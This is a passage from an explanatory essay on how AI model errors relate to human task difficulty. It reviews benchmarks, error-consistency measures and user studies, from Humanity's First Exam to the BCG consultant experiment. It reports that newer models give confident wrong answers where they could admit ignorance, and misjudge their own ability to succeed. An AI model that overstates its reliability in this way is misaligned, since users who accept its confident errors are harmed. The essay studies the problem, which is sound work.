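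However, Morris and colleagues also describe jaggedness as a structural property of current AI designs and of the way developers scale them up. They suggest that some training methods might increase it, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for each correct result. This method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, so progress may be slower on errors that are difficult to score automatically. Margondai and colleagues list several areas where people keep a clear advantage, including physical work, where they cite a finding that robots complete only 12 percent of real household tasks. This finding fits Moravec's observation that physical skills that are easy for people can be hard for machines.

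The history of the ARC tests fits both sides of this argument. Models closed each gap quickly once the test existed. But scores on ARC-AGI-2 started under 5 percent in 2025, and a year later its designers built a new test on which the best models scored under 1 percent. Good results on the old test had not removed weaknesses that nobody had yet tested. The designers were looking for weaknesses, though, so the low scores don't show how often ordinary users run into one. In November 2026, the best models still made some errors on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that are easy for people.

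High scores on new tests of easy tasks, achieved before developers could respond to those tests, would be better evidence that easy errors are vanishing. Even if a model answers 300 easy questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people will ask, which a published test almost never is.

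### Many easy tasks and few checks

Even if both claims are largely true, users could still miss many errors, because they may ask far more easy questions than hard ones. Suppose that an AI fails on 4 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, and that a user gives it 950 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Human difficulty predicts failure well here, since the AI is ten times as likely to fail on a hard task, but it makes 38 errors on the easy tasks and only 20 on the hard ones. A user who checks only the hard tasks will miss about two-thirds of the errors. Zhou and colleagues similarly reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models failed more often on harder tasks but were not reliable on easy ones either.

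As errors on easy questions become rarer, people also have less reason to look for them. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of easy questions wrong, so a user checks every answer and catches every error. A new version gets only 1 percent wrong, so the user stops checking. The user now misses one error in every 100 answers, having missed none before.

The user may still be better off. If an undetected error is as bad as doing 20 checks, the user saves 100 checks per 100 answers and loses the equivalent of 20. If the error is as bad as doing 500 checks, as a wrong dose of medicine might be, the user loses more than they save and should have kept checking. The experiments with T and L shapes suggest that it is hard to keep checking when nearly every check finds nothing wrong.

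## How far AI errors depart from human difficulty

ChatGPT 3.5 failed about equally often on easy and hard school mathematics, while the agents METR tested failed more often on tasks that take people longer. Some of this difference comes from the systems and the tasks, and some from how researchers compare machines with people. A model can depart from the human pattern by solving questions that most people get wrong or by making errors on easy ones. Only the second kind of departure produces errors that a user who checks just the hard questions will miss.

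### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues summarise a model's jaggedness across a set of tasks in a single number. For each task i, they work out how far the model's score x lies from the human average μ, in units of the standard deviation σ of human scores:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They then clip the results. Any value above a limit C, such as 3, becomes C, and any value below −C becomes −C, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values z′ across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

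J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse.

Their worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
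| AIME 2025, score out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, or about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and another pair of tasks could easily give a different result. The figures also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline from a general sample. Typical adults would score close to zero on AIME, so if they were the mathematics baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

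A model that never made a mistake would still count as somewhat jagged, with a J of 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1, where people do better. Users therefore can't tell from J how many easy errors to expect.

The index also uses one total score per task, which, like any accuracy figure, does not show which items a model failed. Gemini 3 Pro's z-score on the puzzles would be 0.47 whether it failed puzzles that most people fail or puzzles that nearly everyone solves.

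### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing errors question by question avoids this problem. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency, which uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa (κ). Two agents agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate agents will often agree by luck, so the measure corrects for this. If the agents are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the agreement to expect is

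c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency compares the observed agreement c_obs with it:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose that a person and an AI each get 80 of 100 questions right, and that they agree on 84.

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Agreement | 68% | 84% |

Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 would mean that the AI and the person got exactly the same questions wrong, and a kappa of 0 would mean that their errors overlapped no more than chance predicts. Of the AI's 20 errors, 12 were on questions that the person also got wrong and 8 were on questions the person got right. If their errors were unrelated, the expected numbers would be 4 and 16.

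Geirhos and his co-authors applied the measure to image recognition. Neural networks with different designs made very similar errors, but their errors were only slightly more consistent with people's than expected by chance. Those networks were much simpler than today's models.

Kappa is hard to interpret when one agent is far more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 questions right and a model gets 95, and the person also failed all 5 questions the model got wrong. The model made no errors on questions the person could answer, yet the two agree on only 65 questions. They would agree on 59 by chance, so kappa is about 0.15. A low kappa between people and a strong model could therefore mean that the model's errors are scattered across questions people find easy and hard, or just that the model solves most of the questions people can't.

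### Exams that students have already taken

Researchers have to count surprising successes and surprising failures separately to tell these two possibilities apart. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using 21 language models and four exams whose questions had known difficulty for students. Each medical question, for example, had results from over 300 medical students.

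They treated the AI models as a class of students and fitted the logistic ability model to their answers to estimate how difficult each question was for them. They then calculated the rank correlation between these difficulties and those for students. A value of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

They also defined a savant rate, the share of the hardest third of questions (for students) that over 90 percent of models solved. Their brittleness rate is the share of the easiest third that fewer than half of the models solved.

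| Exam | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Questions that about 90% of models solved | Savant rate | Brittleness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Li and colleagues describe these weak correlations as a profound divergence between people and machines, but almost all of the divergence consists of models solving questions that students find hard. The brittleness rates amount to about six questions in SAT mathematics, one in the Cambridge exam and none in the other two, even though the group included some very weak models, one of which got only 23 percent of the SAT mathematics questions right.

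The savant rate is also less striking when compared with the share of all questions that nearly every model solved. The two rates would be equal if difficulty for students made no difference to the models, and on the medical exam they nearly are. On the other three exams, the hardest questions were only about 60 percent as likely as the average question to be solved by nearly every model, so a user who checked the hard questions would have been looking in roughly the right place.

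A low brittleness rate doesn't show that models rarely fail easy questions, because the rate counts a question only if more than half of the models fail it. If each of the 21 models failed a different 4 percent of the easy questions, every user would encounter errors on easy questions, but the rate would be zero. The rate can detect weaknesses that most models share, and these exams revealed hardly any.

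Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how hard each question would be for students. These estimates were a poor guide to the models' own errors. On average, a model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figure for GPT-5 was 67 percent.

### What an exam can certify

A low number of shared failures on exams would be more reassuring if exams were good at finding a machine's weaknesses. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan questioned whether they are in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. No exam can cover every case to which a concept applies, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out.

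Students who misunderstand how to add fractions often add the top and bottom numbers separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. One or two questions will expose this, and a teacher can assume that a student who answers them correctly can add other fractions too. A model might answer the same questions correctly but go wrong whenever a fraction is written in words, which the teacher is unlikely to test.

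"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats each way of understanding a concept as a rule for deciding which examples fit it. A set of questions shows that a person understands the concept if anyone who answers them all correctly must be using the correct rule. The same questions show that a model understands it only if any incorrect rules the model might follow are ones that people also follow. The paper calls it a potemkin when a model passes such a set without the understanding that passing would indicate in a person. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own line didn't rhyme.

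The argument shows that exam scores could mislead, but not how often they do. The models tested are now old, and people also sometimes fail to apply a rule they can state. Still, the argument affects how to interpret the exam results. GPT-5 scored 95 percent on the medical questions, and a patient who trusts it as they would a doctor with that score is assuming that its remaining weaknesses resemble a doctor's.

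### Common words that models miss

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a weakness of this unfamiliar kind in a word game. In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players get seven letters and try to list every word of at least four letters that they can make from them. Each word must include one particular letter, and letters can repeat. The researchers took 58 daily puzzles from the summer of 2025 and measured each word's difficulty by how many of 10,000 players had missed it. They then gave the puzzles to seven models, in a total of 39 configurations.

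Words that people missed more often also tended to be harder for the models, but the rank correlations were only between 0.28 and 0.42. Even at 0.42, human difficulty accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the models' ranking. The models almost always missed some common words that people found easy.

| Word | People who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91% | 94% |
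| toon | 92% | 92% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| illicit | 84% | 98% |

Thirty of the 39 configurations used small open models from the Qwen3 family, which missed most words of any kind, so high miss rates are partly to be expected. The stronger models did badly on these words too. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, and the 39 configurations found it in 12 of 195 attempts. The nine configurations of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini therefore found it in at most 12 of their 45 attempts. By comparison, GPT-5-mini at its best setting found 68 percent of all words.

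The conditions also favoured people. Players could look at hints, including how many words of each length began with each letter, while the models had no hints and didn't know how many words to look for. But hints would help with any word, so they don't easily explain why the models missed these particular words.

Tuck and Verma point out that most of the words contain doubled or repeated letters. They suggest that models favour typical letter sequences and so fail to produce valid words that look unusual, although they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, users could learn the pattern in the errors, but they wouldn't guess it from playing the game themselves.

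The models also seemed to do worse on the same puzzles. Their rankings of the puzzles had an average correlation of 0.46, higher than any model's correlation with people. However, the correlation between models was measured on whole puzzles, and the correlation with people on single words. A puzzle's score averages over about 47 words, so it is less noisy, which by itself would raise the correlation. The result is consistent with the findings of Geirhos and his co-authors on image recognition, but it is weaker evidence.

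### Following a rope through a picture

The best models have roughly caught up with people on everyday reasoning in text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on it. Its makers used to say on its website that people outperformed every model, the best being Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but they have since crossed that sentence out.

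Much larger gaps remain in vision. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested models on ActiveVision, a set of 85 pictures, five for each of 17 kinds of task that require looking back and forth across a picture. The tasks include following a rope through several crossings and listing the labels along it, counting separate fields in an aerial view, and finding the fabric patches that match a template.

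| | Pictures answered correctly |
|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% |

People took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 failed every picture in 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Without extended reasoning, it scored 2.4 percent, the same as when it wasn't shown the pictures. Extended reasoning at the highest setting cost nearly a hundred times as much and added only 8 points.

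Three participants are too few to show what share of the public could do each task, but all three scored above 94 percent, so the tasks were easy for them. The models dated from the first half or middle of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, these figures may already be out of date.

The models failed in regular ways. They undercounted, and by more when there was more to count. When following a path, they usually lost it within the first one or two steps. When comparing two panels, they missed most of the differences but seldom reported false ones, because they tended to answer that the panels were the same. A user could learn these patterns quickly and stop asking such a model to trace wiring on a diagram. In Anthis and colleagues' terms, the error pattern is clear but badly aligned with what people expect.

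The models did better when they could write and run their own image-processing code, but the pattern of their errors became less clear. With this tool, Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6 percent of the pictures, GPT-5.5 solved 37.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.7 percent. They did best on matching and comparing, where code can measure the shapes, but they often failed to notice when the code went wrong. In one maze, the code mistook a shadowed hedge for a path, and the model accepted a route through it, though Zhang and colleagues say that a glance at the picture would have revealed the mistake. Users of a system with tools would have to know which visual tasks its code handles well, because they can't assume that it is bad at pictures in general.

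### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks than ActiveVision. It tests things that people find simple, including counting, basic arithmetic, following instructions and common sense about physical objects. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants.

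The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Under the strictest measure, a model passed a family of questions only if it answered all four variants correctly across repeated attempts, and the five best models passed 85.8 percent of families on average. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4 percent. The weakest model passed only 18.6 percent, although it scored close to 99 percent when it needed to succeed only once in four attempts.

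Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. ActiveVision exposed the same weaknesses. But 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, so many errors would probably involve pictures anyway. Questions with pictures produced about twice as many wrong answers per question as those without, or somewhat more if some wrong answers on picture questions had other causes. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

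A picture in a question is therefore a useful warning sign for users, unrelated to how hard the question feels. It is not enough on its own, since about a quarter of the errors had other causes.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues wrote each family of questions around a first question, which they kept only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure would look absurd to people. This selection affects what the scores can show, because the questions are not a random sample from everyday life.

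Building a test only from questions a model has failed makes errors on easy questions look more common than they are. Suppose a model always answers 980 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and fails each of the other 20 half the time. Its true error rate is 1 percent. If researchers try each question four times and keep those the model fails at least once, they will keep about 19 questions, all from those 20, and the model's error rate on the resulting test will be 50 percent.

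Choosing questions because models failed them can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose five models each fail every easy question 1 percent of the time, at random. The chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts at a question is 1 − 0.99²⁰, so about 18 percent of the questions will qualify. When researchers retest the models on those questions, the models will average 99 percent without having improved. The good scores on Humanity's First Exam probably reflect both real progress and some of this selection effect.

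The best models get 2 to 4 percent of these questions wrong on a single try. Their error rate on ordinary easy questions of the same kinds is probably lower, because the selection of questions exaggerates error rates. The scores therefore give some support to the view that easy errors are disappearing. The exam has no hard questions, so it can't show whether models fail more often on hard questions than on easy ones.

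Comparing it with a hard exam wouldn't settle the matter either. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the makers of that expert-level test rejected every question that leading models could answer, and that GPT-4o then scored 2.7 percent. Models look worse on both exams than they would on a random sample of questions, by unknown amounts.

Some tests select questions that are easy for people and hard for models. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the researchers revised or removed questions that ordinary people answered inaccurately or too slowly, and in a last step kept the test challenging for the models being evaluated. A test built this way will show people outperforming models even if such questions are extremely rare overall. The researchers note that the last step "does not define human-level validity".

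Zhang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by generating their pictures with a program rather than selecting ones that models had failed. Their scores therefore fairly measure how well the models trace ropes and count fields. But like the designers of the ARC tests, they chose the kinds of task to expose a suspected weakness.

### Lapses and blind spots

Users can learn where a model fails only if it keeps failing in the same places. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same tasks repeatedly and splitting their errors into two parts:

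error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an AI's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means the share of error that comes from variance.

The simplest case is a question that a model gets wrong with probability p, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. The squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and they add up to p. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong on average. One always fails the same 10 questions, so its incoherence is 0. The other has a 10 percent chance of failing each question, so its incoherence is 0.9.

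A user could learn to avoid the first model's 10 questions if they had something recognisable in common. With the second model, a user could learn only the error rate, but asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut that rate from 10 percent to about 3 percent. Asking the first model again would change nothing.

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on academic questions, programming and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question, its errors became much less consistent. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones.

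These results make it less likely that users can learn in detail where an AI fails on long, difficult work. Users may still learn that long tasks go wrong more often, as METR's measurements suggest. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually had the same result, though their count includes tasks that a model always solved. The greater consistency on easy tasks is more encouraging for users, but many academic questions that count as easy for a large model would be hard for most people.

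Humanity's First Exam offers a better view of tasks that are easy for people, and its results suggest that models fail some of these tasks more often than others, but not every time. If a model had a random 3 percent chance of getting each answer wrong, it would get all 16 answers (four attempts at each of four variants) right in only about 61 percent of task families. The best five models averaged 85.8 percent, so their errors must cluster in certain families. But all five scored 100 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could do even the tasks they sometimes failed.

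If about 3 percent of all answers were wrong, and all the errors fell in the 14 percent of families that the models didn't pass, then about a fifth of the answers in those families were wrong. Someone who tries a model on one of these tasks will see it succeed about four times in five, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is reliable on that task.

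## Which mistakes get through, and what they cost

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the damage depends on the user as well as the model:

P(error gets through) = P(wrong) × P(accepted, if wrong)

Suppose a model gets 20 percent of hard questions wrong and its user catches 90 percent of those errors. The user then misses errors in 2 percent of the hard answers. If the model gets only 4 percent of easy questions wrong, but the user catches just 25 percent of those errors, the user misses errors in 3 percent of the easy answers. An uncaught error is therefore more likely on an easy question than on a hard one, even though the model gets easy questions wrong a fifth as often.

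People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. They lose whatever the AI would have saved them, and this loss is harder to notice because nobody sees the work an unused system would have done.

### Predicting one answer from another

Users can't test a chatbot on everything, so they try it on a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make this guess and calls the rule they follow the "human generalization function."

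An ordinary test score assumes a fixed set of questions. But people choose which questions to give a chatbot, and their choice depends on what they think it can do. Let h(x | f) be the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and let t(x, f) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy the user gets is then

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f)

A better model has more 1s, but it may also lead the user to give it different questions.

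In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The user works out what the first model can do and gives it only arithmetic. The user wrongly concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets all 100 of its questions right and the second gets 200 out of 300.

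The second model still produces 100 more right answers, but they come with 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off with it only if the harm from a wrong answer exceeds the benefit of a right one. The argument therefore applies mainly to work where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to catch.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models in which one answers everything the other can, unless one of them is always right or always wrong. The proof requires only that some pattern of choices would produce the reversal, such as a user giving the better model only questions it fails, and real people may not choose so badly.

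### A survey of 19,000 guesses

The researchers ran an online survey to find out what people infer. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, one covering school, university and professional subjects and the other made up of problems chosen to be hard for language models. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions.

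In a pilot with random pairs, people usually did not change their estimates, which is sensible because a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. This produced 18,480 examples. They then showed 492 more pairs to at least eight people each and recorded the majority response, bringing the total to 18,972 examples.

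BERT predicted the revisions fairly well. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it would rank them correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that used only whether the model's answer was right. But the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1 percent of BERT's earlier predictions, so it would probably do less well on ordinary pairs.

People revised their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT predicted an average revision chance of 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model predicts this, although Vafa and colleagues warn that the pattern doesn't hold for every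 pair of questions.

### Confidence in wrong answers

The researchers then compared these expectations with the real performance of eight models. They scored each case as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is the person's expectation that the answer will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who weighs errors this way should use an answer only if b is at least α / (1 + α). With an α of 1, that threshold is 50 percent. With an α of 19, it is 95 percent, which matches the 5 percent chance of error in the earlier examples about checking.

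| Threshold for using an answer | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50 and 90 percent thresholds and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. In their examples, Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got a basic sum wrong. People who had seen the correct economics answer had become more confident that it would get the sum right.

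The evidence for a reversal is weaker than this conclusion suggests. At the 99 percent threshold, GPT-4 scores only 0.013 below Alpaca, a much weaker model. The researchers also divided each model's score by the total weight of its answers, which removes most of the credit for making fewer mistakes. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those answers. GPT-4's score implies that people would have given its wrong answers about a 63 percent chance of being right, compared with about 61 percent for Alpaca's.

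Suppose GPT-4 gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and Alpaca gets 60 wrong. If people accept wrong answers at the rates the study found, they would accept about 13 of GPT-4's errors and about 37 of Alpaca's. These are similar shares of each model's errors, which suggests that people are no better at guessing where a strong model will fail than where a weak one will. The study doesn't show that people would suffer more harm from the stronger model's errors.

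These scores use BERT's predictions of what people would expect after seeing a single answer. Nobody in the survey had to decide whether to use a model. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues measured where models fail and which failures people accept. They studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by a group of scientists. Some were raw models, and developers had trained the others further to follow instructions or to give answers that people preferred.

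The models attempted five kinds of task, with 15 wordings for each. The researchers chose a measure of difficulty for each kind, then used a survey to convert it into the share of people respondents expected to fail.

| Task | What makes it harder | Example | Expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | More carrying | Add 24427 and 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | More letters | Unscramble "efe" | 18% |
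| Cities | Less familiar places | Find the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
| Science | Rated directly by people | Say what shining a light through a diamond can do | 37% |
| Transforming information | Longer text and more changes | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for all the models, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. This supports the view that AI failures follow human difficulty. But the models also failed on some of the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on these, and GPT-4 outperformed its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

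Zhou and colleagues sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response might be a refusal, an excuse or text that didn't answer the question. Early models often avoided questions, but GPT-4 almost never did. As a result, newer models gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

Suppose an old model answers 30 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. A new one answers 60 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. The new model is twice as accurate, but wrong answers make up 95 percent of its failures to answer correctly (38 of 40), compared with 29 percent (20 of 70) for the old model. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

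When the raw models avoided a question, they seldom output an admission of ignorance. Much of their avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which is a fairly safe failure for users because it is obvious. The later models output admissions of ignorance more often, but not consistently, and not often enough to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

Avoidance also rose little or not at all with difficulty, so these models gave reviewers much less warning than a colleague who admits ignorance.

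### Which errors people accepted

In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' responses and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers mainly wanted to know how often people judged an incorrect answer to be correct.

Even when models make errors on easy questions, those questions can be safe if people spot the errors. People did this reliably enough only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. For an anagram, anyone can see whether the proposed word uses the right letters. On the other tasks, people accepted too many wrong answers for the researchers to consider any level of difficulty safe.

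Claims that the study found "no safe range" therefore need some qualification. Besides those additions and anagrams, GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy science questions. Some of the failures were also on tasks that are not easy in the ordinary sense. All three published examples about cities have difficulty ratings above 90 percent, so errors on such questions are weak evidence about tasks that most people can do.

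Participants in this study could recognise hard questions, but they didn't reject more answers as difficulty rose, even though the models were wrong more often. This casts doubt on the earlier examples, in which the user checked every hard answer and caught every error. Knowing that an answer needs checking is of limited use to someone who can't tell whether it is right. Most participants were not experts, though, and an accountant checking accounts would presumably do better.

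Human difficulty thus affects both terms in the formula at the start of this section. Models make more errors on tasks that people find hard, and people have more trouble recognising those errors. People could usually recognise an error on an easy task, but they may not check for one.

### What newer models changed

A Universitat Politècnica de València news release about the study, titled *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, adds that the same problems persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gives no figures, and both models also date from 2024. The release says that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted in 2022 that the mismatch between human difficulty and AI failures might diminish over time, and presents the study as evidence that it had not.

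Sutskever's prediction looks more plausible now, because the best models in late 2026 made few errors on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. The finding that developers were improving models only on harder questions no longer holds for the leading systems.

Models show less sign of improving at warning users when they are likely to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and all were overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, and reasoning models did no better than others.

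Barkan and colleagues also showed models their own earlier failures before the models decided whether to take on a task where failure was costly. Some became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others did not. So a user can't assume a model will decline a task it is likely to fail, even when it has just failed at similar ones.

### A convincing answer to a business case

The 758 consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues were experts working on familiar problems, so they were better placed than most people to catch an AI's mistakes. They all worked for Boston Consulting Group, and their performance could affect their bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, or with GPT-4 after a short course on prompting.

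About half of the consultants completed 18 tasks in developing a new shoe and planning its launch. The researchers had tested these tasks to make sure GPT-4 could do them well. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given both.

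| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 improved the quality of consultants' work by about 32 percent on average and made them about 25 percent faster. On the brand case, it made them less likely to be right. The course seemed to make this worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = .08).

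About 84 in 100 of the consultants solved the brand case without AI, and about 71 in 100 still did with plain GPT-4, so it misled roughly one in six of those who would otherwise have been right. GPT-4's mistake on this case also counts as an easy error for these consultants, since most of them could solve it unaided.

Across 100 such cases, consultants using plain GPT-4 would save about 11 hours of work and make about 14 more wrong recommendations. That is a good trade only if a wrong recommendation does less harm than losing about 49 minutes of a consultant's time, or about 47 minutes for the group that took the course. Bad advice to a chief executive about which brand to back would normally do far more harm than that.

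The consultants' managers would not easily have noticed these mistakes. Graders who didn't know the right recommendation rated AI-assisted ones more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. Incorrect answers written without AI scored 5.3 for coherence, and those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. That put them above correct answers written without AI, which scored 6.0. Only 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that good writing is a poor sign of a correct answer when AI has helped write it.

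However, we can't tell from the experiment how often GPT-4 would mislead consultants in their normal work, because the researchers used a single case and designed it to defeat the model. In One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, Mollick recalls that GPT-4 was so capable that they had trouble finding a task where skilled people would consistently beat it. The one they finally found exploited the model's blind spots and led it to give "a wrong, but convincing, answer". A 2026 model might well solve the same case.

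The experiment also doesn't show that the consultants expected GPT-4 to find the same tasks hard that people do. The researchers didn't ask them how well they thought GPT-4 would do on the brand case. The consultants who worked on that case hadn't done the shoe tasks, so they hadn't just watched GPT-4 do well on something similar. They may simply have found its argument persuasive, or been glad to finish sooner.

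### Letting errors through on purpose

A user can have perfectly accurate expectations of an AI and still leave its errors unchecked. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe this with a model of a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. If d is the probability of giving it to the AI, the chance of success is

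p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

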